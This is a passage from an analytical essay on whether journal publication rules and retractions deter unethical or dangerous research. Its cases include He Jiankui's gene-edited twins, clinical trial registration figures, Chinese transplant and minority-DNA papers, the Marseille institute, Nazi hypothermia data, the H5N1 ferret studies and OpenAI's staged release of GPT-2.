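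It also did not discourage others from doing similar laboratory work. By late 2018, a reporter at MIT Technology Review had found ten papers on edited human embryos, eight of them from China. When American scientists published such a paper in 2017, the press called it a breakthrough. Scientists may have changed their minds about editing embryos in the laboratory, which would be a good reason for journals to do the same. Either way, a ban by two journals is unlikely to last when many scientists want to do the banned experiments.

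### The proposed gene-editing registry

In the summer of 2019 a panel of experts proposed a stricter system, in which the World Health Organization would keep an international registry of all gene-editing experiments and journals would refuse papers from any project not on it. Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, called the registry plan "very satisfying". MIT Technology Review suggested that editors might be relieved, because they would no longer have to make such judgements alone and in confidence, as Bauchner had.

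The first half of the proposal went ahead. In August 2019 the WHO announced an initial version of the registry, which drew on its existing database of clinical trials. Journals do not seem to have adopted the second half as a general rule. The ICMJE's registration policy still does not cover experiments on embryos that stay in the laboratory, which the proposal would have covered.

A new registry may not have caught He any sooner. *Nature* already required registration, and He met the requirement with an entry that was more than a year late and had been rejected by the Chinese register. Editors needed to look up the entry's date and status, which they could have done in 2018 and would still have to do under the new rule. A researcher with no plans to publish could also stay off the registry and lose nothing.

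### Do embryo-editing companies need journals?

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and, despite the ministries' ban, Gibson describes him as working on embryo editing again by 2024, in an independent laboratory in Beijing. In June 2025 He announced a plan to move to Austin, Texas, and said he did not want money from Silicon Valley investors, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review. Other people did. Three American start-ups attracted attention that year with plans to edit embryos:

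- Bootstrap Bio, in California, considered starting human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it might avoid American regulation, as a Bloomberg report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project described.
- Manhattan Genomics, in New York, recruited a well-known IVF doctor and two biologists from a primate research centre as scientific contributors.
- Preventive started with $30 million, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

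The first two have already closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months and returned its investors' money. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted in April 2026, attributed the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Journals played no part in them. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

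American law is a more direct barrier to the birth of a gene-edited baby than any journal editor. A company needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to try a new technique on people, and Congress has barred the agency from considering applications that involve edited embryos. Privately funded editing in the laboratory is not banned outright, and a company can do it without disclosing much. In November 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) noted that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would target or which techniques it would use.

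At this stage the companies still have some use for publication. Tie's company has to convince doctors and regulators that its method is safe, and a paper in a good journal would carry more weight with them than a press release. Academic scientists who advise or work with such companies also have reputations to protect. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that three organisations for cell and gene therapy called in 2025 for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. An adviser who joins an attempt at a pregnancy therefore risks the disapproval of colleagues as well as editors.

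Researchers who take company money still publish. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University posted a preprint on bioRxiv about changing single letters of DNA in human embryos, with support from Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos. The team did not try to start a pregnancy. Even so, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor said the work might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and opened the way to enhancement. bioRxiv had told He's publicist that it might reject his work, but it reasonably hosts this paper, which reports laboratory research that created no children.

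Journals would have much less influence over a company that already had a clinic and customers. Parents desperate to avoid a disease might accept the company's own figures, or the sight of a healthy child, as evidence, and their fees would pay for the next attempt. A clinic in a permissive country could operate this way for years without submitting a paper.

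## Have journal rules and retractions changed what researchers do?

Medical journals have changed researchers' behaviour on a large scale at least once, by announcing that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. In the year the rule took effect, researchers registered more than eight times as many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, as in the year before. There is less evidence that retractions change behaviour. Journals have retracted more than a hundred papers on transplants, forensic genetics and infectious disease, mostly because of doubts about consent or ethics approval. Most of these retractions came years after the research, and it is hard to find researchers who changed their practices because of them.

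### Trial registration before and after 2005

In September 2004, the ICMJE announced that trials starting enrolment on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling anyone, and that trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, only ClinicalTrials.gov met the committee's conditions for a register in 2004, which included non-profit ownership and free online access, so its records are a good place to look for an effect of the rule. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* breaks down the trials by year of registration and source of funding, and its figures add up as follows.

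| Year | Public funding | Mixed funding | Industry funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 472 | 35 | 233 | 740 |
| 2004 | 612 | 47 | 498 | 1,157 |
| 2005 | 4,792 | 1,627 | 3,534 | 9,953 |
| 2006 | 3,921 | 1,133 | 3,120 | 8,174 |
| 2007 | 4,853 | 1,448 | 3,641 | 9,942 |
| 2008 | 6,065 | 1,530 | 4,632 | 12,227 |

Some of the 2005 total was a backlog of older trials that had to register by September. But in 2006, after that deadline had passed, researchers still registered about seven times as many trials as in 2004. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the trial-reporting checklist, also credits the ICMJE's policy with a substantial increase in registrations.

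Other pressures also encouraged registration. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* recounts that the WHO also supported registration. But the lawsuit embarrassed drug companies, and registration rose almost eightfold for publicly funded trials, compared with sevenfold for the companies' trials. Congress greatly extended the legal duty to register in 2007, which may explain the high figures from 2008 onwards but can't explain the jump in 2005.

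In Japan the effect did not last. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations on one Japanese register peaked around September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. They stayed flat even after April 2007, when registration became a condition of applying for some government health research grants, and grew quickly only from April 2009. The review concentrated on domestic academic trials, and many of the researchers may never have expected to publish in the ICMJE's journals, so the rule may have given them little reason to register.

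### Why drug companies registered their trials

Drug companies resisted trial registration at first. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, reports that they and many researchers feared it would be a burden and stifle competition, but that the response after the ICMJE acted was overwhelming. The companies most likely complied because they needed journals. Regulators allow a company to sell a drug, but doctors decide whether to prescribe it, and companies use articles in respected journals to persuade them.

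Registration was also cheap. The model from the first section shows why this matters if we add c, the cost of complying with a rule. A researcher who complies gets w + v − k − c, and one who doesn't gets w + (1 − p)v + pf − k. Complying is therefore worthwhile if

c < p(v − f)

The profit w and the project's cost k have dropped out because the researcher gets w and bears k in either case. With the company's figures from the earlier table, the right-hand side is 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.8. That company would register its trial if registering cost less than 0.8, even though no journal could make it abandon the project. For a drug company, v is probably much higher than 3. The chance of detection can also be close to 1, because an editor can look up the registration date in a public database in a minute or two. Copying the rule for AI or any other field would take a requirement that costs as little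 to meet and is as easy to check.

The companies did not always register their trials fully. Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov checked entries made between May and October 2005. *Compliance of clinical trial registries* reports that they found 76 per cent of company records gave a primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. A company that leaves this blank can choose its main result after seeing the data. Researchers could also edit their entries. According to the breakdown by year, 5,352 of the 9,953 trials registered in 2005 had a changed primary outcome by October 2012, though some of these changes may only have filled in a blank.

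Some researchers published trials without registering them. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 per cent of trials in the ten medical journals with the highest impact factors were unregistered. Another study put the share at 39 per cent for published trials in MEDLINE, a much wider database. Researchers who skipped registration therefore had little need to turn to obscure journals, because some of the best still accepted their work.

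Editors eventually began to check registration more closely. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* examined 239 trials submitted between 2019 and 2023 whose registration had worried the journal's editors. These cases suggest that, after 15 years, many researchers either had not heard of the rule requiring prospective registration or expected an exception. Registering late remains an easy way to appear compliant, as He Jiankui did with his entry in the Chinese register.

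### Chinese transplant research

A rule about organ donors requires much more than a database entry, because an author who used organs from executed prisoners cannot fix the problem afterwards. According to *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China*, over 90 per cent of the organs transplanted there before 2010 came from prisoners. Some editors acted early. Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* that the journal would not consider transplant papers without evidence that the donor had consented freely. *Liver International* decided to retract a 2016 study and banned its lead author for life from submitting to the journal, according to Medical Brief's *Journal retracts organ study over executed Chinese prisoners concerns*. The authors denied that any of the organs came from executed prisoners.

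*Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (2019), led by Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, measured how well the rest of the literature met the standard. Her team searched three databases for English-language papers, published from January 2000 to April 2017, on people who had received hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China. They found 445 papers covering 85,477 transplants. Of the papers, 324 reported approval from an ethics committee, but only 33 addressed whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and only six reported that the donors had consented.

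Some of the assurances in the papers were also hard to believe. Nineteen papers that ruled out prisoners' organs included 2,688 transplants from before 2010. China had no programme for voluntary donation after death until a pilot began that year, as the researchers explained in The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?*

Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract the papers pending investigation. In July 2019 PLOS One retracted a study of liver transplants performed between 2004 and 2008. When the journal questioned the authors, they said that most organs transplanted at their hospital in those years came from executed prisoners. They also did not provide proof of ethics approval.

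Few other journals moved so quickly. By October 2025 journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, about a tenth, and at least 17 still carried expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). Rogers's team had published its findings in a well-known journal, and *The Guardian* had covered them, but the team did not follow up with the individual journals. A volunteer from the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China, a campaign group, wrote to each journal in late 2024 and 2025, and Rogers thinks this led to the latest retractions. Elsevier says it first learned of the problem in August 2023, more than four years after the review came out.

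The retractions continued in 2026. In August *Molecular Oncology* retracted a 2012 paper on liver transplants performed from 2002 to 2007. Two hospital review boards had approved the study, but the authors gave no information on the donors and did not answer the publisher's questions. The editors also found duplicated graphs, so they had a second reason to retract.

Chinese transplant researchers seem to report more than they used to, at least in some papers. A 2026 study from a military hospital in Fuzhou, *Preoperative CT-derived skeletal muscle phenotypes, postoperative complication burden, and long-term survival*, describes who coordinated the supply of livers, which relatives had to agree in writing and which committee reviewed the donations. Such a statement suggests that the authors know what editors expect, but it is weak evidence about where the organs came from.

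If surgeons now use fewer prisoners' organs, the Chinese government's policy is a more obvious explanation than journals' rules. China began moving towards voluntary donors in 2010 in response to international criticism, and editors' objections can only have been a part of that criticism. In December 2014 officials promised to stop using prisoners' organs completely, but the law did not change afterwards. *China's organ donation figures appear to be falsified, study claims* (Wise, 2019) reports that the official number of voluntary donations follows a simple equation too closely to be credible. *Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ Procurements Remain Active in China* (Cook, 2026) describes an investigation for the same campaign group that found more than 100 such doctors still practising.

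Researchers whose transplant paper was rejected would have had many other journals to try, since the 445 papers appeared in 173 journals. *Transplantation Proceedings* published 65 of them, more than any other journal. Researchers could also publish in Chinese-language journals, which the review did not cover, so a fall in the number of suspect papers in English would not prove that the research had stopped.

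### DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans

In forensic genetics, scientists use DNA to identify people or infer their ancestry. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has spent years asking journals to investigate papers that rely on DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. He doubts that people could freely refuse to give a sample when the police were involved in the research. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) reports that in August 2020 he had a dossier of roughly 80 papers and told the site that over 100 papers on vulnerable minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police.

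The ethics statements in such papers have given little assurance. In the case that prompted the Retraction Watch article, the corresponding author admitted to the publisher that the study lacked the committee approval claimed in the paper. An editor who checked only for a committee's name would have accepted the ethics statement in another retracted paper, but according to For Better Science (2021), the committee it named belonged to the forensic institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

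Journals usually retracted the papers because they doubted the consent, and some authors objected. Every author opposed the retraction of the paper with police approval. When *Human Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from across China in December 2021, three authors agreed, including both lead authors, The Intercept (2021) reported. It was the third such retraction that year by a Springer Nature journal. The ministry's chief forensic scientist had co-authored the papers retracted in the earlier two cases. *The New York Times* had written about both papers in 2019, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*.

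In 2024, the Wiley journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from 2019 to 2021, which Zhou (2024), in *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies*, calls the largest mass retraction over human rights concerns up to that time. South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* reports that one publisher has defended judging papers individually and sees no merit in boycotting a whole country. Judging papers individually is fairer to Chinese geneticists who obtained proper consent, but it requires a separate investigation of every suspect paper.

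There is little sign that the retractions stopped the research. In June 2022, after the Springer Nature retractions, *Forensic Sciences Research* published a similar study sponsored by China's Ministry of Justice. Moreau objected to that one too, according to Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*. Oxford University Press acquired the journal the following year. Police forces collect DNA for their own purposes and would keep most of the benefit even if every journal refused their papers. University scientists who work with them have more to lose, and Moreau wants journals to deny them the credit of an international publication. But a future drop in papers with police co-authors could mean that researchers had switched to Chinese journals or left the police off the author list, rather than that they had stopped the work.

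### The Marseille institute

Scientists at the IHU-Méditerranée Infection in Marseille had an even easier outlet, a journal with close ties to their own institute. When Frank and colleagues first examined 456 of the institute's papers, they found that *New Microbes and New Infections* had published 135 of them. Many members of the institute sat on the journal's editorial board. No one has shown that the scientists turned to it as a weaker journal after being rejected elsewhere. But with this outlet available, a rejection elsewhere would have mattered less to them, and outsiders who complained to the journal might be complaining to the authors' own colleagues. Frank and colleagues also wrote to Elsevier, the journal's publisher, and got no satisfactory answer at the time.

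The response grew after their study came out in 2023. That November, Elsevier announced that it had appointed an independent adviser, and it later issued expressions of concern for 170 papers from the institute. In their 2026 follow-up, Frank and colleagues counted 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern across all publishers by April 2026. Elsevier's investigation was still going on. Editors persuaded the investigators to withdraw their concerns about 18 papers, so the complaints were not always right.

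Journals have mostly issued warnings so far. Of the 374 papers whose approvals the investigators could read, editors had retracted 27 and put expressions of concern on 200. The other 147 had neither. Journals had retracted only 11 of the 258 papers that cited the stool-sample approval, 09-022.

After the French magazine *L'Express* covered the problems in 2021, researchers submitted two more of the 258 papers citing that approval. Two of the institute's researchers replied to the complaints in a preprint, since withdrawn. They relied on a university ethics committee that had found problems in only two of 269 articles, although journals had already retracted 11 of those articles.

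French authorities could change conduct at the institute more directly. In June 2022 the medicines regulator, the ANSM, halted a study in which researchers had taken rectal and vaginal swabs from students at the institute. The original approval document required a favourable opinion from an independent regional committee, which the researchers never got. According to the ANSM, the institute supplied a version of the document without that condition. The regulator also filed a complaint about an illegal clinical trial of hydroxychloroquine. The French government began legal action that September, after a critical report by government inspectors.

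The institute later got new leaders. In May 2025 a national evaluation body, the HCERES, reported that the old leadership had systematically broken French and European rules on clinical research, and recommended that the institute and the university help audit their publications. If researchers in Marseille now follow the rules, regulators and new management are probably the main reason, because they intervened before journals had retracted many papers over ethics. The outsiders who found the repeated approval number also helped by sending their list to the ANSM in July 2022.

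### How long retraction takes

Even when a journal agrees with a complaint, it may take years to act on it. The delays vary widely:

| Retracted work | Journal | Complaint to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| One paper on Tibetan DNA | *PLOS ONE* | 3 months |
| One paper on DNA from across China | *Human Genetics* | 18 months |
| Eight papers on liver transplants | *Clinics and Research in Hepatology and Gastroenterology* | 26 months |
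| 18 papers on minorities' DNA | *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* | Almost 3 years |

In the quickest case, described by the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Moreau told *PLOS ONE* that Chinese security forces might have helped collect blood samples from hundreds of Tibetans. The editors asked the authors for evidence of consent and retracted the paper after deciding that the documents did not settle their doubts. *Human Genetics* asked similar questions but took six times as long, from June 2020 to December 2021, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Science Papers Retracted For Using Non-Consensual DNA Samples From Tibetans And Uyghurs*. A longer investigation may give authors a better chance to answer, but many never do. None of the authors replied to the journal about the eight liver transplant papers, and neither did those whose transplant papers the publisher Karger retracted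 in 2025.

The complaint may also come late. The *Molecular Oncology* paper stood for 14 years before its retraction, long enough for its authors to have used it in applications for jobs, grants and promotion. In the model, a researcher who expects a retraction that late expects to get almost all of v. By then they have little left to gain from the paper, so they may also ignore an editor's questions. Large cases take especially long. Journals were still retracting papers by Joachim Boldt, the German anaesthesiologist whose false claims of approval led to mass retractions, more than a decade after the scandal. Retraction Watch had counted 240 retractions by July 2026.

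Retraction also does little to stop other scientists from using a paper. The Marseille institute's 2020 paper promoting hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 has over 6,000 citations, and the journal did not retract it until 2024. Orrall's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study of one researcher's suspect trials, published in 65 journals. Scientists kept citing the trials after editors had flagged them, probably because reviews and databases already included them. Jodi Schneider, who studies the quality of scientific information at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was not convinced that the finding would apply to other researchers' papers.

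### Studies that never began

A journal's rule would do the most good by preventing a harmful study from starting, but a prevented study leaves almost no trace because there is no paper to reject or retract. Three of the four cases here came to light because somebody found problems in published work, so they are mostly evidence about researchers whom the rules failed to deter. Far more researchers may have applied to an ethics committee because they knew a journal would ask, or dropped an idea that no committee would approve.

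Registration is easier to study than ethics review because it creates a dated public record. Ethics committees also keep records, but most are private, as the Marseille investigators found. If committees published the number of applications they received, researchers could compare fields whose journals began to require approval with fields whose journals did not. An increase in applications would suggest that the requirement worked, unless a new law or funding rule took effect at the same time. The figures would still leave out researchers who never applied.

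Researchers could ask scientists in surveys whether they had ever abandoned a project because they could not publish it, but scientists may not want to admit that they considered an unethical study. Counting published papers that lack approval would not settle the question either, because the number would fall whether scientists had given up such studies or had just stopped sending them to journals.

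## Should journals ever refuse true results?

An editor can believe a paper's results and still have a reason to refuse it. One reason is that the researchers may have wronged the people they studied. If a team infects patients without asking them, refusing its paper may discourage similar experiments, provided researchers know in advance that editors will refuse. Another team may be able to get the same result properly and publish it. The other reason is that the results may help somebody do harm. A paper showing how to make a deadly virus more contagious is dangerous however well the team behaved, and refusing it usually delays the spread of the finding without stopping it.

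### The case against publishing tainted results

The *New England Journal of Medicine* later adopted Henry Beecher's rule against publishing improperly obtained data. In a 1990 editorial, Marcia Angell, one of its editors, gave three reasons for the rule. Researchers want to publish, so refusing their improperly obtained data deters them from collecting it. Refusal also protects the principle that a participant's welfare comes before the science, because small exceptions would weaken that principle over time. And it shows the public that scientists themselves do not value knowledge above everything else.

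The Tuskegee syphilis study illustrates the second reason. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African American men with untreated syphilis, deceived them, and continued the study after penicillin became widely available. Angell (1997) recalls in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* that one physician defended the study as a "never-to-be-repeated opportunity". An editor who publishes unethically obtained results because nobody could get them again relies on a similar argument, although the editor decides after the harm is done.

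Some critics object to benefiting from a wrong at all. Jay Katz, a physician on the Yale Law School faculty, thought it impossible to repudiate evil and benefit from it at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* But complicity comes in degrees. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, argue that a patient who receives a treatment has not collaborated with the Nazis, but a researcher who knowingly selects their data has chosen to build on what they did. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues instead that a causal link to an earlier wrong does not make today's research wrong, and that scientists ought to use the old results if the benefits are large enough.

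That reply is more convincing when the abuse has ended. Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues accept in *Clamping down on unethical research* (2020) that editors may sometimes publish unethical research from the past, but not while the abuse continues. They called on journals to stop publishing Chinese organ transplant research altogether, because nobody could verify that the organs came from volunteers. Such a ban also excludes surgeons who used volunteers' organs but cannot prove it.

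Editors can't easily settle the matter by appealing to respect for the victims, because victims and their families disagree. One survivor of the Dachau concentration camp, who knew two Belgians subjected to the experiments there, saw no reason why researchers shouldn't use the results. A man whose grandmother died in a camp challenged researchers to read the data with photographs of the tortured prisoners beside it. Farahani and Janhonen discuss a proposal to give victims or their families control over the data, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes prevailed.

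### The Dachau hypothermia experiments

In 1942 and 1943 Nazi doctors at Dachau put prisoners in tanks of ice water or left them naked in the cold. They wanted to know how long German airmen could survive in the North Sea and how to rewarm them. They used about 300 people and killed 80 to 100. In 1945 Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor who investigated the experiments, urged American rescue services to adopt one of the Nazi doctors' conclusions, that a hot bath was the best way to rewarm someone.

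The Dachau hypothermia data became controversial in 1988, when Robert Pozos, a hypothermia expert at the University of Minnesota, asked publicly whether he could use it. Pozos could not let his volunteers cool by more than 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, so he had to guess what happened at lower temperatures. Two years later the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of the Dachau records by a surgeon, Robert Berger. He found evidence of falsification and unsound methods, and said the data "cannot advance science or save human lives", according to the Jewish news agency JTA. If Berger was right, medicine lost nothing by refusing the data. One letter in *Nazi science*, a collection of replies by Marantz, Bengershom and colleagues, complained that the journal had printed the data it wanted to ban, but an editor can hardly show that results are worthless without discussing them.

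In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, Pozos disputes Berger's verdict. Trained scientists worked alongside Sigmund Rascher, the doctor whom Berger distrusted most. The non-fatal part of the cooling curves matched records of American pilots rescued from cold water. Researchers have also confirmed, with proper safeguards, that another person's body heat is a poor way to rewarm someone. These checks make the data more credible, but they also suggest that scientists could have learned much of this without the Dachau experiments. German researchers had already found in animals that fast rewarming worked, and a Russian scientist had reported it in 1894.

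Even people who have studied the records describe them differently. Pozos writes that alcohol did not affect how fast the prisoners cooled, but the Los Angeles Times reports that it made them cool faster. According to the American television series NOVA, Alexander later decided that the results were unreliable. The data was probably less valuable than it looked in 1945, though nobody could check the lowest temperatures without repeating the killings. Pozos eventually concluded that scientists should not use the data as a benchmark.

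By then it was too late to keep the data out of medicine. At least 45 articles had drawn on Nazi experiments since the war, starting with one in *JAMA* in 1946. Caplan (2021) warns in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* that such information silently becomes part of medical knowledge, and he wants teachers and authors to explain where it came from.

### Deterrence and exceptions

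Refusing the Dachau data could not have influenced the doctors who collected it. They worked in secret, and Rascher's letters to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, asked for money, tax reductions and a new apartment. A refusal can deter only people who are still planning experiments and expect their results to be refused. Similarly, American courts exclude some illegally obtained evidence to deter illegal searches, but the rule gives police officers a reason to get a warrant only if they know about it before they search.

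Under *7.2.2 Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, data from cruel experiments should "virtually never" be published. An editor may make an exception if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exists, and people would certainly die without it. In 1997 the association's delegates had asked for a ban on any use of such data. Its ethics council preferred a narrow exception, partly because silence about the experiments might look like denial that they had happened.

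The danger is that unapproved experiments are especially likely to produce unique data, because nobody else was willing to do them. A researcher who expects an important result may therefore expect an exception. In the model from the first section, the academic facing careful venues stopped because the project would return 4.6 and cost 6. Suppose an editor who notices the missing review publishes the paper anyway with probability q. The expected return becomes

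1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (10q + 2(1 − q)) = 4.6 + 6.4q

This exceeds 6 once q is above about 0.22, so the academic now goes ahead if editors seem likely to make an exception for one important paper in four. Very few results meet the AMA's requirement that people would certainly die, which keeps q low.

Editors who allow no exceptions still have to decide which research is unethical. In 1997 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial in Uganda that tested drugs to prevent tuberculosis in adults with HIV and gave some of them a placebo. American guidelines already recommended preventive treatment for such patients, but the evidence came largely from people without HIV. Committees in Cleveland and Uganda had approved the trial, but the editors still had some misgivings. They деliberated at length without reaching agreement, then published the trial with an editorial giving Angell's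 doubts and another opposing placebo groups in future trials. In 2016 Public Citizen, in its *Outrage of the Month*, accused the journal's later editors of breaking their own rules by publishing a trial of surgical trainees' working hours. Researchers who follow these disputes can't be sure what the journal will refuse.

Other editors also seem more flexible about doubtful cases. Of the 34 who answered Angelski and colleagues, six would publish ethically uncertain research because its data was valuable, but 11 would do so because some grey areas deserve discussion.

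### The dispute over He Jiankui's manuscript

In December 2019, MIT Technology Review printed excerpts from a leaked draft of He Jiankui's paper on the gene-edited twins, a year after the journals had considered the paper. The magazine had asked a dozen experts what should happen to the rest, and they all wanted to read it but opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal.

Paula Amato, an IVF doctor at Oregon Health & Science University, worked with a team that edited embryos in the laboratory. She wanted journals to refuse the paper because publication in a prominent one would bring notoriety. George Church, one of *JAMA*'s reviewers, feared the precedent.

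Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted the manuscript made public. He had seen a full draft in November 2018 and noticed that the editing had gone wrong, as he explains in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019). The data showed mosaicism, meaning that different cells in the same embryo had different edits, but the draft did not mention it. The team had tested only a few of the 200 to 300 cells in each embryo, and the untested cells grew into the girls. Parts of their bodies might therefore lack protection against HIV or carry harmful edits that nobody had looked for. International committees were then drafting rules for embryo editing, and a Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, hoped to do what He Jiankui had done. Musunuru thought that neither the committees nor the Russian authorities could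 judge such plans properly without the data.

Musunuru and Amato disagreed less than it might seem. Musunuru did not want a journal to reward the work, and he thought keeping the manuscript secret mainly preserved its author's chance of publishing it later. If somebody else releases a manuscript, the author gets much less credit and no journal has accepted defective ethics approval, so Church's fear of setting a precedent carries less weight.

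A journal article would have been hard to justify under the AMA's rule. The data was unique, but no independent scientist had taken blood from the twins to verify the edits, and nobody could say that people would certainly die without the paper. The rule fits data that doctors want to use to treat patients, but Musunuru wanted people to see this data because the experiment had failed and another team might unknowingly repeat the failure.

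The decision also affected the twins, who might need medical care. Church thought that letting all scientists see the manuscript might help them judge whether and how to monitor the girls' health. But the girls might prefer never to learn about the experiment, and publishing their genetic data could make them easier to identify.

### Condemnation, or release without credit

Some editors in the 1970s wanted to publish every scientifically valid paper and identify any ethically suspect methods in an accompanying editorial. Ingelfinger was uneasy about this because the editor would have to accuse a colleague in public. He also pointed out that critics can be wrong about a procedure. One had attacked coronary angiography, the X-ray imaging of heart arteries, believing that doctors could do little about what it showed. But if the first experiment lacked consent or approval, the procedure's later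 success does not change that.

Condemnation also leaves the author with a published article. In the model, the academic goes ahead if the outcome after detection is worth more than 3.75. To deter the academic, condemnation would have to remove at least 6.25 of the 10 that an ordinary article is worth, and a startling result might lose less than that. MIT Technology Review heard that *JAMA* might print He Jiankui's paper in an unusual form, perhaps labelled as a "rejected" manuscript. The label would have made the editors' opinion clear, but the paper would still have brought him the publicity that Amato worried about.

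Releasing data without crediting the researchers who collected it is a better way to deter unethical research. In 1988 Caplan proposed that the Nazi data should be hard to locate, and that its users should explain its origin but not credit the Nazi scientists. Farahani and Janhonen suggest a central registry under UNESCO, with a board that would include representatives of the victims and approve each use. Researchers would have to show that their work was important, for example because it concerned a life-threatening condition.

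A closed registry may suit data that only a few specialists need. It would have been a poor place for He Jiankui's manuscript, because Musunuru's warning had to reach regulators in several countries and anyone thinking of copying the experiment. The excerpts in MIT Technology Review conveyed the warning reasonably well. Readers learned about the flaws from outside experts, and He Jiankui did not get a journal article. But the magazine had the manuscript only because it was leaked. An official inquiry could have released the full text with the twins' private details removed.

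Releasing the manuscript was also risky because an account of one team's mistakes could help the next team edit a baby more competently. In virus research, that kind of risk can be the main reason to refuse a paper.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects. The dispute over the papers was not about consent or a forged approval.

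In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel them, but the editors were willing to consider this if the government could send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to look for the same mutations in wild birds. The government never set up a workable system for doing this.

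The board reversed its position in March 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board reviewed revised manuscripts and concluded that they would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations could help surveillance. Its members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as sensitive technology and required an export licence before he could send it abroad. He applied under protest in April and received the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

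The licence applied to Fouchier whichever foreign journal he chose, while an editor's decision covers only one journal. This difference matters more for dangerous findings than for tainted ones, because refusing to publish dangerous information works only if every other outlet refuses too. If a journal rejects instructions for making a virus and the author posts them on an obscure website, anyone can follow them. He Jiankui would still lose most of the credit if he had to post his paper there, so refusing it may deter others.

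Editors can take milder steps than refusing a paper. In *Should all medical research be published?* (2018), Thomas Ploug argues that they are morally responsible for harm that publication causes. According to BioEdge's summary, he suggests that editors ask authors to discuss possible harms and tone down one-sided claims, or publish critical comments alongside the paper. These steps may help when the danger is that newspapers will exaggerate a finding, but they would not make a list of mutations less useful to somebody who wanted to build the virus.

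### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. The company withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, then released larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

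OpenAI itself decided to delay the full release of GPT-2, with no journal or conference involved. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model, but some critics suspected a publicity stunt. The absence of visible misuse does not settle the argument, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage.

Other people could also build their own version. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same size in a day for $672. Withholding a model may therefore delay others by months or years, which helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

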